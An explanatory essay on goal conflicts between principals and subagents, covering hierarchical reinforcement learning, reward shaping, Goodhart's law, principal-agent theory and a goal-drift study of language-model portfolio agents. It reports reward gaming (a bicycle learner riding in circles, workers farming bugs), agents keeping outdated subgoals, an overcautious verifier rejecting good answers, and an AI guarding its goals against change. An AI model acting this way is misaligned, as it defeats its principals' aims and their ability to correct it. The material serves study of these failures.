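# Goal conflicts between an agent and its subagents

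## What a subagent is and how a mind comes to have one

An agent that hands part of its work to a helper must give the helper a goal, and that goal can differ from the agent's own. The problem occurs in firms with departments, in people with competing motives and in computer programs that start other programs. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of an agent designed to build houses. A house needs stairs, so the agent might start a second process to build them. If that process cares only about stairs, it has no reason to leave room for the kitchen. Demski and Garrabrant want a stair-builder that cares about stairs only in the context of houses, but it is difficult to get one without putting a second complete house-builder inside the first.

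An agent is a system that chooses its actions by their likely effects. Theorists usually describe its goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. The house-builder is the principal, the agent that delegates work and whose goal is the standard for judging that work. The stair-builder is a subagent, meaning a part, process or helper that does delegated work and chooses its own actions by some objective. Getting stairs into the house is a subgoal, an aim the principal pursues because it serves a further aim. A successor is an agent that replaces the principal or carries on its work, including the principal itself after it has changed its own workings.

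Principals often cannot measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The house-builder might score its stair-builder by the number of steps it lays in a day. This would track useful work well enough until the stair-builder discovered that steps in a staircase leading nowhere also count. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimizes it strongly. Demski and Garrabrant list four forms of the law, which differ in how the link between proxy and goal breaks.

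### Why the parts end up with different aims

Nobody sets out to build an agent whose parts fight each other. Demski and Garrabrant trace such agents to subgoals, pointers and search.

Subgoals come from the need to split a task. Thinking has no single indivisible step, so an agent facing a problem it cannot yet solve must break it into smaller computations, each with a narrower target than the whole. Splitting also moves the choice of targets away from whoever set the original task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this argument about pairs of AI agents. When one agent assigns part of a task to another, it sets that agent a goal, so the pair has a freedom to choose goals that neither has alone. As the chain of delegation grows, the human's original instruction constrains the intermediate subgoals less and less, though it still constrains the final result to some degree.

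A part is useful because it works on a smaller problem, which makes it hard to fix the conflict by giving every part the whole goal. A stair-builder that had to weigh the plumbing, the budget and the family's plans for the attic would save the house-builder no effort. So the principal gives the part a pointer, an indirect reference to the larger goal, such as a score or an estimate of how well things are going. The part then optimizes that reference. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can get a part to do a task, as opposed to convincing the wider system that it is doing the task, without giving it the entire goal. A more capable successor could at least be made to learn the principal's values, but a subsystem that is supposed to be smaller than the whole cannot sensibly take on that job.

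Demski and Garrabrant are fairly relaxed about parts that someone designs deliberately, because they think an agent that knew how to delegate its goals reliably could handle both subgoals and pointers. But at some point the agent will have split the problem as far as it knows how, and must fall back on search, or trial and error. Machine-learning researchers, for example, already find it easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system themselves. A search keeps whatever scores well, which may itself be a process that optimizes for something (the literature calls it a "mesa-optimizer"). The principal may then not know that the part has an aim at all, whereas it would at least know what it had handed out if it had assigned a bad subgoal.

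An agent could avoid conflicts with subagents by not creating any. For example, it could search over many ways of making stairs without making anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant raise this idea but doubt that it works, because a powerful enough search through a rich enough space can produce optimizers even if nobody wanted them. The approach looks sound for modest searches, but anyone using it would still need to tell which parts are agents.

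### Helpers and later selves

Agents can also acquire a part with a different aim by changing themselves. Standard theories of rational choice leave this out because they place the agent outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant compare that agent to a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Their "embedded" agent is inside the world it acts on and smaller than that world. Because it is made of the same materials as the world, it can change its own parts as it would change anything else.

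For such an agent, they argue, its future self is just another part of the environment, and there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. Suppose the house-builder spends the winter rewriting its planning program, and the new program builds the houses in spring. We could call the new program a helper that the old one wrote or an improved version of the old one, and the houses would be the same. Either way, the old program had to specify a goal that it may not fully understand, in a form that a more capable program would follow. It also had to leave the new program free to do things the old one could not foresee, since a successor that can only do what the old program would have done is hardly worth building.

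An idealized reasoner can keep its goals more or less by leaving them alone. It starts with every hypothesis about the world and learns only by ruling some of them out, which is called Bayesian updating. The standard defense of Bayesian updating is that it prevents the reasoner's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold every hypothesis, so it has to revise its beliefs in messier ways and loses this guarantee.

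Demski and Garrabrant concede that the equivalence has a limit. An agent that builds another agent from scratch faces the problem of giving it the same values more directly than an agent that trusts its future self, because the future self starts as a copy of the current one, while a new helper may start from nothing. The two problems are therefore alike in structure more than in difficulty. This similarity explains why work on "tiling", an agent's approval of successors that reason and choose by its own principles, applies to both self-improvement and building helpers.

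### When a part counts as an agent

A house-builder might use a subroutine, a thermostat and a planner. The subroutine calculates how many steps a staircase needs by dividing the height between two floors by the height of a step. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. The planner uses a model to predict the results of each available action and picks the action whose results score best. All three do delegated work, but it is much less clear that all three have aims of their own that could conflict with the principal's.

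*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test by which an agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm setting its prices with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Looking only at what the rock does would never reveal that its fit is an accident, so the test has to cover circumstances that did not occur.

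Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If the cheese is instead on the right only a tenth of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change goes left. The mouse should also go left if the cheese keeps its original probabilities but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. An experimenter can find out which changes affect the mouse's choice by changing these rules one at a time, with enough repetitions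 for the mouse to notice each change.

The same experiments separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If we cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that where the mouse stands no longer affects whether the cheese arrives, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because its position was only a subgoal. We can test the stair-builder the same way, by arranging for the stairs to make no difference to a house and telling the stair-builder so. If it wanted stairs for the sake of the house, news about timber and slopes should stop affecting what it does. If it keeps adapting its methods to get the stairs built, it wants stairs for their own sake, which is a problem for the house-builder.

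The subroutine is not an agent by this test, because it would return 16 even if the carpenters started reading its output as the number of windows. A planner passes if its model is updated to reflect the change. An existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater were rewired to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by reinforcement, that is, from rewards, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy generally does not once training has stopped. On this account, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

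A part with frozen parameters is not necessarily harmless. A thermostat cannot work around a homeowner who unplugs it, but a policy with fixed parameters may have learned, across many training situations, to respond to obstacles it can observe. For example, a language model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, yet an assistant that reads in its instructions that the "save" command now deletes files will normally stop using it. The test looks for this kind of adaptation. It matters to a principal whether the deployed part can adapt, regardless of how it came to be that way.

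Other writers have different views of what counts as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a definition under which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on where an observer draws its boundary and what the observer takes its goal to be, and the paper concludes that any judgment about agency is relative to such a frame. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent, because it only compares the temperature with its set value and does not appraise what is significant. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because calling a system goal-directed only describes how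 well a formal model fits it.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of this. Their method labels something a decision or a goal only relative to the variables the modeler chose to include. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates the reward each action will earn. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it picks, and the critic's utility is higher the closer its estimate comes to the actual reward. A detailed diagram shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser one, with fewer variables, shows a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate. They reject a third, which treats the critic as an agent but not the actor, because an analyst relying on it would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The modeler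 therefore has some freedom in choosing a frame, but some frames lead to false predictions. This position seems better than the view that agency depends entirely on the observer.

The method groups decisions by the goal they serve, so it cannot distinguish a perfectly aligned subagent from its principal. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot with exactly the same utility function, it identifies one agent instead of two. They treat this as a flaw to fix.

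### Whether the parts of a mind are agents

All this assumes that subagents are real, which is disputed for human minds. Critics from cognitive neuroscience object that most components of a mind are nothing like agents. They argue that planning relies heavily on a tightly connected set of higher brain areas that can run only one line of strategy at a time. On this view, someone who wants coffee, then wants to finish a letter, then wants to sleep is one planner whose current goal keeps changing. The goals compete for attention through learned associations with reward, but the brain plans only for the current goal. Others find this too simple. They point to cases such as a person on a budget who feels an urge to order a pizza quickly, before noticing the price, which looks very much like one motive working around another.

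If the critics are right about brains, the conflict still exists, but it is between a person's earlier and later selves. Someone may want to sleep well and an hour later want to stay up. These two selves are an agent and its successor, and by Demski and Garrabrant's argument, this is the same delegation problem. The objection also has little force for software, where a principal can start several planners that run at once.

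Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, takes a more permissive view of composites. He focuses on cases where it is useful to treat both layers as agents, such as a corporation and its departments, a state and its citizens, or perhaps a person and the person's drives. His criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a thing as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does. A corporation meets this criterion, unlike a random crowd. The larger agent can also be the weaker one, as with a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but far less than any of its members. Treating both layers as agents answers the claim that a mind must be either one agent or many. It does not show that the subagent model of the brain is useful, which the neuroscientific critics deny, and Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account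 of what separates a real composite agent from a collection of agents that happen to be together.

A reader's review of Kulveit's post gives a small model in which two agents do not together form a third. Call a decision intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the uniquely best choice. Two players each choose heads or tails, or flip a fair coin to decide. If both flip, each player's choice can be intentional, since each may believe that the other's move depends on its own. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because two coin flips produce an even mixture of four outcomes, and under any utility function a mixture scores no higher than the best outcome in it. The pair could have had that outcome for certain by agreeing on it.

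A whole agent can also be divided into parts, and in many different ways. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favors. Agents are combined by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the agent's weight, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. For example, an agent evenly split between stairs and windows is the equal-weight combination of a part that favors stairs 80 to 20 and a part that favors windows 80 to 20, since √(0.8 × 0.2) is the same for both outcomes. It is also the equal-weight combination of two parts split 90 to 10 in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. The mathematics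 therefore cannot show that a given set of parts is really there, and they say explicitly that the parts need not match any identifiable circuit in a trained network.

Their framework is more informative about who gains from a combination. They measure a part's welfare by the average logarithm of the probability that the part itself gives to the outcomes that occur. In the example, each part does worse under the even split than under its own 80 to 20 split. Lee and colleagues show that with only two possible outcomes, no weighting of two differing agents can make one better off without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. But they also prove that an agent can gain from joining a larger group while one of its own subagents ends up worse off.

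## Subgoals that are met at the expense of the whole

Suppose a robot has to get from a room to a loading dock. The room has a left door 3 steps away and a right door 5 steps away, but the dock is 10 steps from the left door and only 4 from the right. The robot's planner splits the trip into "leave the room" and "go to the dock", and gives each job to a subagent that tries to finish in as few steps as possible. The first subagent takes the left door. The second then takes 10 steps to the dock, which is the best it can do from there. The trip takes 13 steps, when it could have taken 9 through the right door.

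The robot takes the wrong door without any part having bad motives or hiding information, and it would do so even if every part had a full map of the building. The 4 wasted steps are an agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one that delegation produced. They arise because the subagent can "leave the room" by either door, and where it ends up matters to the principal but does not affect the subagent's score. The left door saves 2 steps inside the room but adds 6 outside it. If the dock had been 5 steps from the left door, the same subagent would have made the correct choice by luck.

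### Best for each part and best for the whole

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines this conflict precisely. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own, and the program learns a policy for each one by trial and error. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A policy for the whole task is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the programmer's division. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy earns the highest score on that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. In our example, going left is recursively optimal and going right is hierarchically optimal.

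Dietterich's own example is a maze in which a robot loses one point per move and must get from the left room to a goal in the right room. The upper door is worth −2, because the goal is two moves beyond it, and the lower door is worth −6. If both doors are scored equally in the subtask of leaving the room, a robot that starts near the lower door will use it. Dietterich fixes this by adding the value of continuing from each door to the subtask's score. In the two-door example, the added values are −10 for the left door and −4 for the right. Leaving by the left door then scores −3 − 10 = −13 and leaving by the right scores −5 − 4 = −9, so the subagent goes right.

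These values also work better than ordering the subagent to use the right door. From a spot 1 step from the left door and 8 from the right, the left route takes 11 steps and the right route takes 12, so a subagent given the exit values correctly goes left.

The drawback is that the numbers −10 and −4 describe the rest of the building, which the subagent was supposed to be able to ignore, and they change whenever the destination does. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality, the weaker standard, because a subtask solved without reference to its context is easy to reuse. A subagent that has learned to leave the room quickly can do so whatever the destination, but one that has learned the best exit for the dock may choose the wrong one for the cafeteria. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the programmer passes facts such as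 the destination only to the subtasks where they matter. Those subtasks then have more situations to learn about.

Someone also has to find the exit values. Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 that a program could guess them, solve all the subtasks, recompute the values from the solution and repeat. They proved that this process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. However, Dietterich points out that solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem whole, and speed was a large part of the reason for dividing it. In his experiments he set the values by hand, giving 0 to acceptable endings and a large penalty, such as −100, to all others.

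This worked well on his problems, but he found it easy to make mistakes about which endings to accept. Suppose the robot in the maze can also move back west, and the programmer counts the right room's subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most places in the right room, so the robot goes back through the door. It then completes the left room's subtask by leaving that room, and the cycle repeats forever. The robot never reaches the goal, even though both subagents complete their subtasks every time.

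In other cases a designer can reduce the information a part needs. Dietterich describes a taxi that uses a unit of fuel per move and loses 20 points if it runs out. The top level should decide when to refuel, and the subtask that drives to a given place should be able to ignore fuel. But the penalty arrives while the taxi is driving, so the driving subtask cannot predict its score without tracking the fuel. Dietterich's solution is to split the reward by hand, so that points lost for moves count against the driving subtask and points lost for running out count against the top level. He found this easy in every problem he had studied, but left open how a program could do it by itself.

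### Rewarding progress

Even an agent that does the whole task alone may wander for a long time before it learns what to do if its reward comes only at the end. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. These rewards are subgoals too, and can compete with the main goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it collected rewards while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

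*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of places toward a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with each move. The designer adds 3 points for every move forward, so a move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains a point every time it goes forward and back. If later points count as much as earlier ones, it earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for every move back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

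Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this fix works in general. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how good it is to be there. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner then receives the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. The theorem is that these added rewards never change which policies are best.

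To see why, add them up along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle of the path is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the two ends remain. If the task always finishes in a final state with a potential of zero, the term for the end of the path is zero. If the task goes on forever, that term shrinks toward zero as long as γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The learner also can't earn anything by going in a circle, because it ends where it began.

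Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

Potentials also give designers a safe way to reward subgoals. Klassen describes an experiment from the original paper in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was roughly the negative of the work remaining, so each flag raised it by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. If the designer estimated the trip at 40 steps, collecting a flag would be worth 8 points.

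The theorem covers an agent that continues to the end of the task, which matters for delegation. In the two-door example, with no discounting, let each place's potential be minus the number of steps left on the best route. The potential is then −9 at the start, −10 at the left door, −4 at the right door and 0 at the dock. An agent that makes the whole trip gains 9 points from the added rewards through either door, so the right door remains better by 4 points. But the subagent that only leaves the room stops collecting rewards at the door. If it goes left, it loses 3 points for its steps and 1 more because the potential falls from −9 to −10, which totals −4. If it goes right, it loses 5 points for its steps and gains 5 from the rise in potential, which totals 0. It therefore chooses the right door, for the same reason that it did under Dietterich's exit values.

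So the added rewards do change the best policy for a subagent whose job ends partway, which is what the principal wants here. But bad estimates can also lead the subagent to the wrong policy. If the designer mistakenly gave the left door a potential of 0, the subagent would go left, while an agent making the whole trip would still learn to go right.

Bad estimates can also hurt an agent that does the whole task, but only by slowing it down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) considers learners that keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. It proves that giving such a learner these added rewards has the same effect as raising its initial estimates for each state by that state's potential. Given the same experience, a learner with the added rewards and one with the raised estimates would make the same choices under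 almost any standard method of choosing actions. The potential is therefore like a first guess that experience later corrects. If that guess is too pessimistic, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

A subgoal can also stop being useful while the subagent is still working on it. Dietterich built this into a simulated taxi task, in which the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 after the taxi has picked them up and moved one square. In the basic version of MAXQ, a subtask runs until it is complete, so the taxi keeps driving to the old destination.

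Dietterich's remedy is to choose again from the top level at every step. He proves that this is never worse than letting each subtask finish, provided the program has learned the values of its subtasks correctly. But the top level can learn what a subtask leads to only when the subtask finishes, so constant interruption would hinder learning. He therefore let subtasks run for up to 500 steps at first and cut this limit by 10 after each trial, until the program was choosing again at every step. Choosing again at every step would not help the robot with the two doors, because its planner would still choose to leave the room and the subagent would still head for the left door.

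Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used "subgoal stomp" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for cases where a subgoal replaces the goal it was meant to serve. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* distinguishes two forms. In one, "supergoal replacement", the agent starts with the right goal and loses it. Similarly, a person might set out to get rich in order to live better, but after years of hard work care only about money and take little pleasure in what it buys. Outside AI, this is usually called goal displacement.

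In the other form, "subgoal specified as supergoal", the agent never had the right goal, because the designer gave it one of the designer's own subgoals as its final goal. For example, a manager who wants good software might pay workers a bonus for every bug they find and fix. The workers, pursuing the goal they were given, may then cooperate to produce as many easy bugs as possible.

The distinction matters for prevention because careful specification would help the software manager but not the workaholic, who started with the right goal. GreaterWrong suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI would prevent its own goals from being replaced, since it could expect to achieve less of what it currently wants if they changed. If so, greater intelligence would give some protection against supergoal replacement, but it would make a wrongly specified goal worse because the AI would defend that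 goal too.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models drop a subgoal once it has served its purpose. Each model managed a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. Its final goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but its instructions told it to maximize profits first, until the fund met a set target such as a certain size. The stocks were either profitable and dirty or clean and less profitable, so no single purchase could serve both aims. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. The researchers then checked over 10 more quarters whether the model went back to reducing emissions, which its instructions said included selling its dirty stocks.

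They measured two kinds of drift on scales from 0 to 1, comparing each run with one that had no profit phase. Drift through action was the shortfall in the share of available money that the model put into clean stocks. Drift through inaction was the excess share of dirty stocks it still held at the end. They ran each condition 20 times, with and without pressure from news articles and emails that argued for profit.

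All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree, and they drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through action in 240 runs, but its score for drift through inaction was 0.72 after 64 quarters of pursuing profit followed by pressure to continue. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, so checking only an agent's new decisions would miss much of the drift.

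Arike and colleagues also tested pressure without a subgoal. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models assigned to maximize profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models assigned to minimize emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift. Models still drifted in the experiments with a profit phase, which used the stronger wording throughout.

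The follow-up tests suggest that the models were copying what they had done before, rather than valuing profit for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell well below its original level, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the record of how the model had built it, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the model's past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the amount of gibberish. Most of the correlations in the gibberish test were not statistically significant, and they call it only suggestive. But the results together make it worth trying to give an agent a fresh start after it finishes a subgoal, though it would lose anything else it had learned along the way.

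Starting over with a new agent may not help if it reads the old agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made reducing emissions the temporary goal and profit the final one. The newer models resisted pressure almost perfectly when there was no subgoal, and most of them also did well after a 32-quarter subgoal. In a further test, GPT-4o mini did the first part of the task and continued for 10 quarters after it should have switched goals, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within the next 10 quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the holdings they had inherited.

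Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though some of it may be misunderstanding. In a related test, GPT-5 mini stopped drifting once the prompt made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held. The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to rank patients, only two failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the same way.

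### When a role overrides the task

In a system with several agents, a subgoal can become one agent's permanent job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) studies a system that answers questions by searching for information. A planner splits up the question, two searchers gather evidence, a verifier checks their work and a summarizer writes the answer. In one example, the searchers have already delivered a good answer, but the verifier keeps rejecting it and sending them back to revise, which can turn a success into a failure. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its own goal of admitting only answers that are beyond doubt.

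A verifier might also reject good answers because it cannot recognize them, and its rejections would look much the same. Either way, the system as a whole performs worse. When Shen and colleagues added an untrained verifier to a single search agent, the agent's average score over seven sets of questions fell from 42.7 to 41.6 out of 100, and its turns per question rose from 6.4 to 7.8. When they trained the verifier on the quality of the final answer, the score rose to 44.9 and the agent took 6.8 turns per question.

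They also added a supervisor to the five-agent system. It read the messages between the agents and could attach advice or send a message back for revision. An untrained supervisor that intervened at every message lowered the average score by 7.14 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1, even though its only purpose was to keep the other agents on task. After training, a supervisor that intervened just as often raised the score by 5.34 points, with 11.9 turns. All the agents ran on small models, so the numbers may be quite different for larger ones.

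The training resembles Dietterich's repair for the two doors, because it scores each choice by what happens afterward. At a given point in a task, the supervisor tried four interventions. The system ran to the end twice after each intervention and twice without one, and the supervisor learned from the difference in the final scores. Nobody had to work out the value of each choice in advance, but each comparison required running the rest of the task ten times.

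## Measures, hidden information and what a subagent is rewarded for

Even a well-designed score can fail if the house-builder has to rely on the stair-builder's own account of what it did. Suppose the house-builder rewards the stair-builder for a report that the stairs will hold 300 kilograms. The stair-builder can build strong stairs and test them, or it can skip the test and write the report anyway. Both earn the same reward, so the house-builder faces Demski and Garrabrant's question of how to get the work done and not just a convincing report. The house-builder could test the stairs itself, but then it would be doing some of the work it wanted to hand over.

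### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists call this a principal-agent problem and study it in employers and employees, or shareholders and managers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to teams of language-model agents. Hidden action, also called moral hazard, means that the principal cannot observe what the subagent does on the job, such as whether a builder tested the stairs. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the subagent knows something relevant about itself before it takes the job, such as that it has never built a spiral staircase. Either can cause agency loss. The principal can respond to hidden action by monitoring the work or rewarding results. It can respond to hidden information by screening subagents, for example with a trial staircase that an incompetent builder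 would get wrong.

Rauba and colleagues list several obstacles to a software principal inspecting its subagents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a subagent reads material that its principal never sees. The principal could read the subagent's parameters, but nobody can easily work out what those numbers compute. The principal often can't see the subagent's reasoning either, and the explanation the subagent gives afterward may not match that reasoning.

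Hidden action can cost a principal money. Suppose a principal sends a subagent to look for gold and sees only what it finds, not whether it made an effort. A good find is worth 2,000 to the principal and a poor one 500. The chance of a good find is 2/3 if the subagent makes an effort and 1/3 if it doesn't, and effort costs the subagent 30. Under a flat wage the subagent earns the same either way, so it makes no effort. The principal then gets 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000 on average, minus the wage, which can be zero if the subagent has no other job to go to.

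The principal could instead pay a bonus only for a good find. Effort costs the subagent 30 and raises its chance of the bonus from 1/3 to 2/3, so the bonus must be at least 90 to make effort worthwhile. With a bonus of 90, the principal pays 60 on average. The finds are worth 1,500 on average with effort, so the principal keeps 1,440.

If the principal could see the effort, it could pay 30 for it directly and keep 1,470, so the agency loss is 470 under the flat wage and 30 under the bonus. The 30 lost under the bonus goes to the subagent, which earns 60 on average for an effort that costs it 30. The principal could recover this 30 by paying 60 for a good find and charging a fine of 30 for a poor one, if the subagent can pay the fine and doesn't mind the risk. Rauba and colleagues have a similar example with an effort cost of 10 and a bonus of 100, but by the same reasoning a bonus of 30 would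 be enough there.

Unlike employers, programmers can often write the subagent's goal themselves. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats incentives as a workaround for a principal that cannot reprogram its agent, such as an employer who cannot remove a worker's dislike of hard work. It adds that programmers also need workarounds when an old system or a software library makes some behavior hard to get. Designers sometimes deliberately give a subagent a dislike of effort by deducting points for long answers or heavy computation. The same calculation then applies as in the mine example. If the subagent loses 30 points for a thorough search that raises its chance of success by a third, success must earn it at least 90 points to make the search worthwhile.

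### Rewarding one task out of several

The bonus works because the principal wants only gold from the mine. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. They showed that when the tasks compete for the agent's attention, strong pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose the subagent has 10 hours to divide between searching for gold and maintaining the tunnels, and the value of the mine is the hours of searching multiplied by the hours of maintenance. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the subagent earns a flat wage and doesn't care how it spends its hours, it has no reason to disobey an instruction to split them evenly. If the principal adds a bonus for gold, the subagent searches for all 10 hours, and the mine is worth 10 × 0 = 0. A smaller bonus would not help,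 since the subagent would still earn nothing extra for maintenance.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be best even when the principal has a good measure of one of the tasks. They also suggested putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. This could suit software, where adding a subagent often takes few resources. One subagent could receive a bonus for searching while another, with no bonus to distract it, looked after the tunnels.

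### Goodhart's law inside one mind

A measure that covers the whole job can still fail once a subagent optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains the law's four forms in detail, and all four can occur inside a single mind. For example, a house-builder might have a planning part that proposes designs and an evaluating part that scores them.

In the regressional form, each score is the design's true value plus some noise, so the best-scoring design out of a thousand is probably one that the evaluator overrated. If true values and errors follow normal distributions with the same spread, a design that scores 3 points above average has an expected true value only 1.5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this.

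Demski and Garrabrant point out that the house-builder can at least avoid disappointment by correcting its scores for the expected error. In the example, this halves every score's distance from the average, so the house-builder picks the same design but expects less of it. Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In a case they describe, true values follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the noise either adds or subtracts exactly 10. If the average value is zero, a design that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, while one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so a house-builder that understands the noise would pick the design with the lower score.

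The damage also depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely valuable designs. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value, so searching harder eventually makes the result worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes these different strengths of the effect without requiring the error to be independent of the goal.

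The extremal form appears when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose the evaluator has learned from ordinary houses that a smaller stairwell is better because it leaves more space for rooms. A planner that optimizes strongly enough for this will propose a stairwell 20 centimeters wide. A weaker planner, choosing among a few conventional designs, would not reveal the problem. One proposed defense is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

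In the causal form, the planner raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, where one model often scores the answers of another. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the scoring model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

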